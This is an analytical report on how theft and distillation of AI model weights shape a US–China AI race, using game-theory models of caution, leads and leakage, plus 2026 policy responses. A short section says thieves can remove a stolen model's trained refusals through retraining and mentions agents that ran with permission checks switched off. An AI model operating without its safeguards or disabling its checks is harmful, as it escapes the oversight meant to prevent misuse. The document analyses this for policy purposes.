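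A shortage of copies of a stolen AI model may matter more than a shortage of bombs did. Even one bomb could destroy much of a city, so a handful was enough to end the American nuclear monopoly. But a few copies of a model would help mainly with spying and hacking.

The biggest difference between stolen model weights and stolen bomb designs is how quickly they lose their value. The American bomb design from 1945 was just as deadly in 1949, even though better designs existed by then. A stolen model that took four years to put to use would be nearly worthless, since in 2026 it would be older than GPT-4. In this respect weights resemble the microchips that East Germany kept stealing while it fell further behind, although a thief can use weights much sooner than a chip design.

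## Whether a lead that can be stolen is worth racing for

A state that races to build better AI spends money and electricity, and takes risks, in the hope of gaining a lead. If a rival can steal the winning model, the lead may not last long enough to justify this. A high chance of theft therefore weakens the case for racing, which means that a state that protects its laboratories' model weights also gives itself a stronger reason to race.

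Theft also reduces what a state loses by coming second, because a loser that can steal the winner's model does not have to go without one for long. When the leader secures its weights, the follower can no longer catch up this way and has more reason to try to win outright. Better security could therefore make both states race harder. This drawback is easy to overlook, but it does not justify leaving weights unprotected, since criminals and other states could steal them too.

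### Two versions of the argument

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the argument against proposals for an American crash programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They accept, for the sake of argument, the supporters' belief that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that rival governments know this. But rivals may still keep pace if their spies can steal the programme's research and models, and if security is too tight for that, rivals that expect to lose may attack the programme instead. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme security could drive away talented researchers and would concentrate the work in fewer places, making it easier to attack.

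Katzke and Futerman's argument about spies fits poorly with another of their assumptions. They say that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it brought a very rapid leap in military power, because rivals could match gradual improvement with programmes of their own. But after such a leap, the leader might need only a few weeks alone with the new model, and a thief that took three months to steal a copy and get it running would be too late. Spying undoes a lead more reliably when progress is gradual, but in that case, by their own account, there was probably no decisive advantage to win.

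Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) avoid this problem in *Against racing to AGI*, a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every mental task. They doubt that any single leap in capability would let one state dominate another. If models advance through numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate a state at level 15 but not one at level 29. To dominate, a state would then need a very large lead, which is hard to build while a rival can steal the weights and has the skill to use and improve them.

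They set out their case as a series of payoffs, in which a higher number is a better result for the state:

| Result for a state | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Supporters of racing think a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Counting the dangers makes a race worse for both states, but racing remains the better choice whatever the rival does. Doubts about the lead then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, so a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. This reduction reflects sabotage and gradual progress as well as theft, so it does not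 measure the effect of theft alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also say that only the order of the payoffs matters.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the better choice in every case. This is only narrowly true, because with the final payoffs a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races. Even a small chance that the rival will race therefore makes racing the better choice. For theft to make holding back the better choice, it would have to push the payoff for racing alone below 3. At 2.5, for example, a state would hold back as long as it put the chance of its rival racing below one in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead break the tie by adding the benefits of cooperation to the payoff when neither state races.

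### Gain and fear

Suppose, as an invented example, that a state spends 4 units of resources on a sprint for a lead, which is worth 10 units if the state keeps it and nothing if a rival steals it. If the chance of theft is *p*, the state's average net gain is 10(1 − *p*) − 4, which is positive only if *p* is below 0.6. At a 70 percent chance of theft, the state would lose 1 unit on average and would do better not to sprint. If better security cut the chance to 50 percent, it would gain 1 unit on average and would sprint.

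Now suppose that the rival will take the lead if the state holds back, and that falling behind has a payoff of −3. The state should then sprint if 10(1 − *p*) − 4 is greater than −3, which is true for any *p* below 0.9. Sprinting is more attractive here because the state avoids falling behind even if spies take the model, since theft leaves the two states level. If the payoff from falling behind were below −4, the state would sprint even if it were certain that its model would be stolen.

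Theft therefore weakens the hope of gain much more than the fear of falling behind. This seriously limits the argument, because fear is a large part of the case for racing. Katzke and Futerman describe supporters of an American programme as wanting to stop an adversary from winning the race. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might even accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Officials that frightened would be unlikely to stop racing because spies might steal some of the gains.

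Fear of falling behind weakens somewhat if both states can steal from each other, because the one behind can try to catch up by stealing the leader's model. If it had an even chance of succeeding, its average loss from falling behind would be 1.5 instead of 3, and it would sprint only if the chance of its own model being stolen was below 75 percent. If it were sure of succeeding, that threshold would return to 60 percent.

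The case for racing out of fear also depends on the rival being able to take the lead by itself. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States stops, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cared only about national survival would go ahead, but that would give China something to steal. If a stolen copy in Chinese hands were as bad for the United States as a Chinese original, building would be more dangerous than stopping once the chance of theft passed about 11 percent. That is a harsh assumption, because the United States would have the same model for its own defence. But when a rival is unlikely to build superintelligence on its own, racing to build it first can make the rival more likely to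 get it.

Nobody can estimate a realistic *p* from past cases, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no publicly confirmed weight theft up to December 2025. The example also overstates the loss from theft. In the earlier calculation, a thief seven months behind closed four months of the gap. If a lead's value is proportional to its length, the remaining three months would still be worth about 4.3, so a sprint that cost 4 would be barely worthwhile even if theft were certain.

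### How long a lead has to last

A leader that can use its advantage quickly has less to fear from theft. If the chance of theft is 5 percent a month, the leader has an 86 percent chance of still having its lead after 3 months, 54 percent after a year and 29 percent after two years. In the first example, sprinting was worthwhile if the leader had a better than 40 percent chance of keeping its lead. At 5 percent a month, it would have to finish using the lead within about 18 months.

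An intelligence service with a model that finds software flaws better than any other could break into many foreign networks within weeks, and a later theft of the model would not undo this. Military dominance would probably take longer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on historical research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that states can quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, a state would have to build large numbers of weapons such as drones. A government that wanted to outproduce its rival would therefore have to protect its models for years.

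By the same arithmetic, a leader that already has the better model has a reason to hurry. If it can use its lead in one year instead of two, its chance of finishing before a theft rises from 29 to 54 percent. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a related "digital first-strike" incentive, which arises because weights are easy to copy and the first state to deploy AI weapons might gain an advantage that its rival could never reverse. A state that expects theft may therefore decide not to start a sprint, but rush if it is already ahead, leaving less time for safety testing.

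A completed theft may make the leader push further as well. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that each decide when to stop developing a dangerous technology, and suggest that the model could also apply to states. They assume that a company's gain from pushing further, relative to its current profits, is at least as large when its rival is more advanced. For example, a company with 90 percent of a market can increase its sales by at most a ninth by winning the rest, while a company with half the market could double them. A theft that let the rival catch up would put the leader in the position of the company with half the market, giving it more reason to move ahead again.

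Fudenberg and Koh assume this effect, and they do not model theft. The assumption also fits a single theft better than a series of them. After a single theft, the leader can regain the lead by building a better model, but if the rival can copy each new model within weeks, that lead will last only a few weeks.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) does not discuss theft, but it models two states choosing between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In the model, a smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause more attractive. But when the states are almost level, each is strongly tempted to race, and both do so unless they expect a catastrophe to be extremely harmful.

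A state that expects spies to steal whatever it builds has less to win, which favours a pause. Once spies have stolen a model, the gap between the two states is smaller, which favours racing and could make a previously cautious government reckless.

### Companies that race for customers

The examples so far assume that a state sets its own pace. But in the United States, private companies build the frontier models, and they have their own reasons to hurry. According to *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a model's profitability depends on how far ahead of its competitors it is, so even a market leader loses value quickly if it stops improving. The paper calls this the Red Queen effect, after Lewis Carroll's character, who must keep running to stay in place. A foreign spy agency that runs a stolen model in secret takes no customers from the company, so the company has about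 as much reason to race as before.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows how strong this commercial motive could be. In Gan's model, several laboratories compete for a prize, and a catastrophe at any one of them would ruin them all. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 0.12, for example, means a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

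*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth for arriving a month later), κ is how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. With three laboratories, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half, the delay has to lower the cumulative hazard by about 0.083. A single rule for the whole industry would accept the delay for only 0.0025, because the prize goes to one of the laboratories however slowly they all move.

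If a thief undercut the American companies and halved the prize, π would fall from one half to one third. Each laboratory would then delay for a reduction of about 0.058, still 23 times the figure for a common rule. Even so, the race would slow considerably. When Gan halves κ, which lowers the threshold somewhat further, to about 0.045, the laboratories take 29 months instead of 18 to get from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. Gan chose κ to make the model produce a fast race, so these figures illustrate the commercial motive but do not measure it.

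Distillation may reduce the value of a lead more than secret weight theft does, because the Chinese companies that copy American models' outputs sell the resulting models or give them away. Governments can affect the pace of AI development through contracts, subsidies and permits for data centres, so a government that no longer valued the lead could at least stop pushing companies to go faster.

### Research that leaks to competitors

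Economists have long studied a more general version of this problem. A company that pays for research usually captures only part of the benefit, because competitors learn from it too, so it may turn down a project that would be worthwhile for the economy as a whole. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, has an optional setting that lowers the return on research to account for this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to exploratory research on AI safety. One company pays the upfront cost and its competitors can use the results, so each company would rather let another pay.

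Gan considers the extreme case of leaking, in which every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, and each one's research adds to a danger that they all share. They slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In Gan's example, they take 69 months instead of 18.

This is the clearest formal support for the idea that leaks discourage racing, but theft is only a weak form of publication because it takes time and may benefit only one side. Gan warns that even delayed publication would bring back part of the contest. With Gan's value of κ, a seven-month lead gives a laboratory odds of about 1.7 to 1 in its favor against a single rival. Cutting the lead to three months, as in the earlier example of theft, reduces those odds to 1.25 to 1, so the leader keeps a smaller advantage.

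In another paper, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader whose knowledge leaks to a follower all the time. The follower advances at its own speed *a*, and leaks of every kind, legal or not, also close a fraction δ of the gap each month. If the leader moves at a steady speed *v*, its lead settles at

(*v* − *a*) / δ

Suppose the leader makes one month of progress per month, the follower makes 0.6 months of progress on its own, and leaks close a tenth of the gap each month. The lead settles at four months. If leaks double, it settles at two months, and any increase in the leader's speed adds half as much to its lead as before. A state that races for the benefits of being ahead might well decide to spend its money on something else.

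A state that insists on a four-month lead would draw the opposite conclusion. If leakage doubled, it would have to speed up by 40 percent, to 1.4 months of progress per month. Leaks can therefore slow down a government that weighs the benefits of racing against the drawbacks and speed up one that wants a fixed margin of safety. It is hard to say which describes Washington, because the people Qian asked there had no clear idea how large a lead would make them comfortable.

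### The follower's choice

A follower that can copy cheaply has less reason to pay for its own research, because it can let the leader make the expensive mistakes and then take the result. East Germany seems to have done something like this, since its industries applied for fewer patents after receiving more stolen information.

But a follower also needs research to understand what it copies. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal made this point in *Innovation and Learning* (1989). They argued that a company's research produces new knowledge and also improves its ability to learn from others, which they called absorptive capacity. In simplified form, the knowledge a company gains is

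*M* + γθ*R*

where *M* is its own research, *R* is its rivals' research, θ is the share of that research that leaks, and γ is the share of the leaked knowledge that the company can use. The important point is that γ rises with *M*.

Suppose the leader does 10 units of research and half of it leaks. A follower that does 2 units of its own might use half of the leaked knowledge, for a total of 4.5 units of knowledge. If it does 4 units and can then use two-thirds of the leaked knowledge, its total is 7.3. The 2 extra units of research added 2.8 units of knowledge, but without the leak they would have added only 2. In this example the leak makes the follower's own research more worthwhile.

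Copying can replace a follower's own research or make it more valuable, depending on how hard the stolen material is to use. Stolen weights work as they are, so they are more likely to replace that research. Applying stolen training secrets takes capable engineers, so stealing them gives the follower more reason to invest in research.

A follower that relies heavily on copying also has trouble taking the lead, because there is less left to copy as it gets closer. In Gan's model, a follower catches a leader that has stopped after ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ months, where *G* is the gap in months, *a* is the progress the follower makes by itself each month, and δ is the share of the gap that leaks close each month. A follower that makes 0.6 months of progress per month by itself, with leaks closing a tenth of the gap, can stay four months behind a moving leader. So can one that makes only 0.2 by itself,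 with leaks closing a fifth. If the leader stops, the first catches up in about five months and the second in about eight.

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind, gets 81 percent of its initial progress from leaks and needs a year to catch a leader that has stopped. Once in front, it would advance at only 13 percent of the leader's full speed. Gan derived the 81 percent from the six-month gap and the year of catching up, which come from a scenario rather than from measurements. But if China's progress did depend this much on American research, the United States could slow down for longer than its measured lead suggests before China overtook it.

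A government that is behind cannot rely on theft alone if it wants to lead, or if it fears that its rival will secure its own weights. Cheap copying has not ended research at Chinese companies. MiniMax and Z.ai, both accused of distillation, use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, though they might use even more if they had nothing to copy.

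## How a smaller gap affects the rivals' caution

A leader that is seven months ahead can spend some of that time testing a new model and fixing its faults, and still release it before its rival has anything as good. If theft cuts the gap to three months, the leader has much less time for this work. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has built much of his policy on this idea. In early 2025 he wanted the United States to use export controls to get two years ahead of China and spend part of that lead on safeguards, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. He worried that if the two countries were level at every stage, nothing would stop either from pushing ahead. In a September 2026 essay, which Qian quotes, he wrote that a larger lead would give democracies "the breathing room we need".

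### A model of caution in a race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this trade-off. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner builds its AI.

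A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team does not care who wins when *e* = 0, while a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the follower has to choose a level of safety more than Δ below the leader's. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. If it lets the leader win, its average payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader therefore chooses the highest level of safety at which the follower gains nothing by overtaking:

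*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = Δ/*e*

If Δ is larger than *e*, the leader takes every precaution.

Suppose that taking every precaution would delay a team by ten months. A seven-month lead is then Δ = 0.7. With an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, so the chance of disaster is 12.5 percent. If a theft cuts the lead to three months, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.375, and the chance of disaster rises to 62.5 percent.

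| Chance of disaster | 7-month gap | 3-month gap | 1-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 0.4 | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Enmity 0.8 | 12.5% | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Enmity 1 | 30% | 70% | 90% |

With a seven-month lead and an enmity of 0.8, the leader spends 8.75 months on precautions, which is more than its lead. It can do this because the follower spends 1.75 months on its own precautions. The follower takes them because it cares somewhat about avoiding a disaster, even one its rival causes. If the theft also made the two states more hostile, the follower would be more willing to skip precautions, and the leader would have to cut its own further.

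The percentages are so high partly because of the model's assumption that a team without any precautions is certain to cause a disaster. If that risk were only 20 percent and the enmity were the same, the follower would drop all its precautions, and the leader would spend all of its lead, and no more, on safety. A theft that cut the lead from seven months to three would then raise the chance of disaster from 6 percent to 14 percent, still more than doubling it but at much lower levels.

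### What each side knows

A thief also learns how good the leader's model is. In the example above, both teams already knew each other's capability. If each team knows only its own, it chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + *e*). A leader with a capability (*c*) of 0.9 and an enmity (*e*) of 0.8 would choose 0.5, whatever its rival's capability. If both teams then learned the gap between them, the leader would raise its safety to 0.875 for a gap of seven months, but cut it to 0.375 for a gap of three. In this example, learning the gap makes the leader more careful if the gap is longer than four months and less careful if it is shorter.

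Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the danger over all the capabilities the teams might have. For two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) with capabilities between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster in their model is zero if neither team knows even its own capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. The danger is lowest in the first case because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead also cannot tell whether cutting corners would help.

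Knowing more about the rival sometimes makes disaster less likely. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability to 67 percent when each knows both.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. The state with the higher score usually wins, but its chance of winning is

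1/(1 + exp(−*md*))

where *d* is its advantage in score and *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a small advantage matters. With an advantage of 0.2, a state wins 73 percent of the time if *m* is 5 and 98 percent of the time if *m* is 20.

They found that when states know each other's capabilities, the average risk is lower in most races but higher in very decisive ones. In their main example, the effect reverses at an *m* of about 6. Knowledge lowers the risk when a weak follower learns that it is too far behind to win and stops cutting corners, but raises it when two rivals discover how close they are. In very decisive races, the increase outweighs the reduction because even a small sacrifice of safety can determine who wins.

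A false belief about a rival can speed up a race, as it did with long-range nuclear missiles. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of missiles by 1959, so the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviets might have prevented a dangerous race by honestly revealing their numbers. But the United States kept building after it learned that it was well ahead, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles.

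Stealing a model's weights is unlikely to calm a follower the way good information can. A follower calms down when it learns that it is hopelessly behind, which is no longer true once it has a working copy of the leader's model. Spying that only shows how strong a rival is would be more likely to reduce the danger. For example, American officials who feared that Chinese laboratories were hiding a much better model might relax if their spies found nothing.

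A thief with a working copy also learns what is possible. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states confident they can build superintelligence are more inclined to race. Moderate doubt makes a pause attractive in more situations, because neither side is sure that racing would produce anything.

### When only the thief knows

In the models of Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., both sides have the same kind of information, but after a secret theft the thief knows much more than the victim. Suppose the leader still believes it is seven months ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.875, while the thief has cut the gap to three months and can build on the copy. The thief can then beat the careful leader with a safety level just under 0.575. The chance of disaster is about 42.5 percent, compared with 62.5 percent if both sides knew about the smaller gap.

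A leader that merely suspects a theft has a reason to cut its precautions, even if nobody has stolen anything. This is a serious problem because the victim of a theft may never find out about it. Better detection would let a leader that had not been robbed continue its precautions with more confidence. If a theft had taken place, however, the leader would learn that its lead was now too small to keep taking them.

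### Could catching up make the follower safer?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the follower never wins, so its recklessness matters only as a threat. A real follower might use a dangerous technology before the leader does. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about when states use a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower won't take that risk unless it catches up, so helping it catch up makes the world more dangerous. But if the rivals are very hostile and the follower is fairly close, it will take the risk for a chance to get ahead, and the shared danger falls if it catches up.

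The United States and China arguably fit the second description, since they are suspicious of each other and only months apart. A theft might make China less desperate, but it would also leave the United States less time for testing. The reassuring result depends on the follower coming to understand the technology as well as the leader does. Stolen training secrets could help with that, but stolen weights give the follower the leader's performance without its knowledge of how to control the model.

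Some experimental evidence suggests that people who are behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers choose between "safe" and "unsafe" development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

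Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. If both players had just chosen safe development, each additional step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. The rival's behaviour mattered more, because an unsafe choice by one player raised the odds that the other would choose unsafe development in the next round by about 80 percent.

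These results only weakly support the idea that a lead makes people careful. For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimates suggest that a lead made another unsafe choice slightly more likely. A state that gained its lead by cutting corners on safety might likewise keep doing so. The effect of a lead was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned to test it, and neither of their two main predictions held up. The players risked only their own winnings, while an AI disaster could harm both countries.

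### Do leaders spend their lead on caution?

This matters only if the leader uses its extra time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States needed a healthy lead partly to have time to get safety right. His essays were reportedly influential in US policy circles, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Amodei made a similar case in a September 2026 essay, writing that slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. He also called for stronger protection against model theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

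The measured American lead over China is about seven months, or perhaps nine if it includes unreleased models, so it would not cover an extra year of caution. But China might slow down too. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six to seven, if their developers could not follow American ones. If so, a slowdown in the United States would give China less to copy. Protecting models from theft would then give the leader more time to be careful, even if the measured gap stayed the same.

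Critics doubt that the United States would use the time this way. Qian argues that American anxiety about China persists even though tests keep showing the United States ahead. If no lead ever feels large enough, there will always be a reason to get further ahead before slowing down. For example, according to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*, President Trump has opposed a slowdown because he wants to protect the lead, and said that "whoever wins AI wins". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes how governments and companies use the race to justify removing safety rules, even though the advantage they hope for may last only months.

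OpenAI's record also supports the critics. In 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly never gave it that much, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. A comfortable lead was evidently not enough to make the company keep its promise.

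Anthropic's decisions in late 2026 are the best evidence on the other side. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had caused the delay and Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. These details come from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a scornful report that quotes his announcement.

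Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". He says the top American laboratories are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of a lead that long. If a theft had cut the lead to three months, the same delay would have used up almost half of it. Anthropic now also waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help with research on later models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. That could use up most of a three-month lead, though other research would continue in the meantime.

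So at least one leading company was willing to give up time for safety. It is much less clear that the United States as a whole gave up any of its lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so the American frontier kept advancing while Anthropic waited. Anthropic may have lost more ground to Google through the delay than the United States lost to China. Other companies might wait too if they could be sure that everyone would. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said they would favour a pause if all their competitors joined in.

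It is also hard to know what Anthropic would have done with a smaller lead. Amodei claims that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that means a sacrifice, but adds that sometimes it doesn't, and sometimes it has no real choice. The delay shows that Anthropic thought it could wait six weeks, but not that it would have been less careful if China had been closer.

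Anthropic spent part of the delay on protecting its weights, so the fear of theft can lead a company to slow down. But that fear can also hinder safety work. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. thezvi reports that the evaluators have not been given quite that much access, partly because the laboratories have intellectual property to hide. Any outsider who can see how a model works could leak something, so a laboratory that worries about spies may let in fewer people who could find its mistakes.

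### Running a stolen copy without its safeguards

A thief can also create a danger that the leader's caution does nothing to prevent. A laboratory trains its model to refuse certain requests, and it also has safeguards outside the model, such as programs that check prompts and answers, and staff who look for suspicious accounts. Someone who copies the weights gets only the trained refusals and can remove them with further training. An intelligence service that steals a model for hacking has an obvious reason to remove them.

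The thief may also know little about the model's faults. Laboratories find these through months of tests and accidents during everyday use. Anthropic, for example, added controls after its agents ran with their permission checks switched off. A thief with the same model would not have those controls and might not know it needed them. It could run its own tests, but a state that stole a model to catch up quickly may not want to spend the time.

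A stolen model is not necessarily more dangerous than one the follower would have built itself. Amodei said in early 2025 that DeepSeek's model was the worst Anthropic had tested at withholding dangerous information about biological weapons, and that it had "absolutely no blocks". This was a competitor's claim about a model that is now old, but if it was accurate, a stolen American model with its trained refusals intact might have been safer than DeepSeek's. A state that kept its stolen copy secret and ran it on a few well-guarded computers would also pose less risk than a company that published an equally capable model for anyone to download.

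But the thief may fail to keep its copy secret. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the US National Security Agency. A month later, hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used one of the tools in WannaCry, an attack that locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. A developer cannot fix a stolen copy of its model, because the copy runs on computers the thief controls.

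Once two states can run the same dangerous AI model, both need to be careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied races in which the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. Each state then has less reason to invest in safety, because its rival's carelessness can undo part of the benefit. In the simplest version of their model, with an enmity of 0.9, each state chooses up to 45 percent less safety when both influence the danger equally than when only the winner's precautions count.

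## How states respond when a rival takes their models

A state cannot take back a stolen copy of its model, but it can guard its next model, punish the thief, limit what the thief does with the copy, or try to damage the thief's laboratories. Before choosing among these responses, its government has to learn that someone took the model and work out who.

### What the victim knows

Distillation leaves a record of prompts, but a laboratory may miss a theft of weights. The first sign may then be a sudden improvement in the rival's models, which is weak evidence. Suppose a government puts the chance that a rival has stolen a model at 10 percent. The rival's models then jump ahead by several months, which would happen 60 percent of the time after a theft and 15 percent of the time without one. The government should raise its estimate to (0.1 × 0.6)/(0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.15), or about 31 percent.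 If the rival's spies use the copy only in secret, there may be no visible jump.

Intercepted messages can supply better evidence, though often years late. American codebreakers identified Klaus Fuchs in 1949 from Soviet cables sent several years earlier. The cables also exposed Theodore Hall, but the United States never prosecuted him, at least partly because a trial could have revealed that it was reading Soviet messages.

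Outsiders have trouble judging an accusation even when a government publishes it. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, lists the American models that several Chinese companies allegedly distilled, but some of the dates do not fit. The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August, and Anthropic did not release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until September. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but both American models still came out after the stated period. This looks more like careless drafting than a false accusation, but it is a reason not to take the advisory's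 details on trust.

The agencies also say that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June 2026, switched it off on 12 June and began restoring it on 1 July. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so it had less than four weeks of access to collect and use the data. That is enough time to improve a nearly finished model, but Fable 5 can hardly have shaped the earlier stages of K3's training. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman was more cautious. He said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied OpenAI's, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

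A government that is sure that a rival stole a model may still prefer to say nothing. An accusation can reveal how the government found out, embarrass the company that lost the model, and create pressure to retaliate when the government wants something from the rival. But silence leaves other laboratories without a warning and rules out open punishment.

American officials became more specific during 2026 about whom they were accusing. In April the White House publicly blamed unnamed entities in China, while the State Department reportedly named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax to other governments, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In July officials publicly accused Moonshot, and in September the agencies named six companies.

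### American measures in 2026

The US government presented four of its main measures that year as responses to the copying of AI models. It gave other reasons for two more measures, which restricted access to models or chips.

| Month | Measure | Stated reason | Presented as an answer to copying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | White House memorandum | Chinese distillation of American models | Yes |
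| April | Bill on model theft, approved by a House committee | Extraction of American models' capabilities | Yes |
| June | Order cutting off foreign nationals from two Anthropic models | A way around one model's safeguards | No |
| July | Threat of sanctions | Distillation by Chinese companies, especially Moonshot AI | Yes |
| September | Advisory naming six companies | Distillation | Yes |
| November | Licences for chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Evasion of existing chip controls | No |

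### Secrecy and tighter access

The mildest response is to make the next theft harder. This is still worth doing after a theft because a stolen model becomes outdated. In the earlier example, a thief that could only run its copy benefited for four months, until its own models caught up. If the victim prevents another theft, the benefit ends then. Tighter security achieves less against a thief that can build on the copy, because that thief has less need for the victim's next model.

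The White House memorandum of 23 April dealt mainly with this kind of defence. In it, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign actors of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models. According to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*, he promised to share intelligence with American companies, help them develop joint defences and explore action against those responsible. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called it the first major US response to the companies' complaints. But The Next Web pointed out that the memorandum was not a binding regulation and announced no sanctions. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described it as an escalation of American technology controls, driven by unease about China's open models.

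Companies can detect distillation better if they share information, since each sees only part of a campaign spread across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They already share some through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. But according to Just Security, uncertainty about antitrust law still limited what they felt able to share in April. The US government solved a similar problem in 2014 by announcing that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. It could easily issue a similar statement about distillation.

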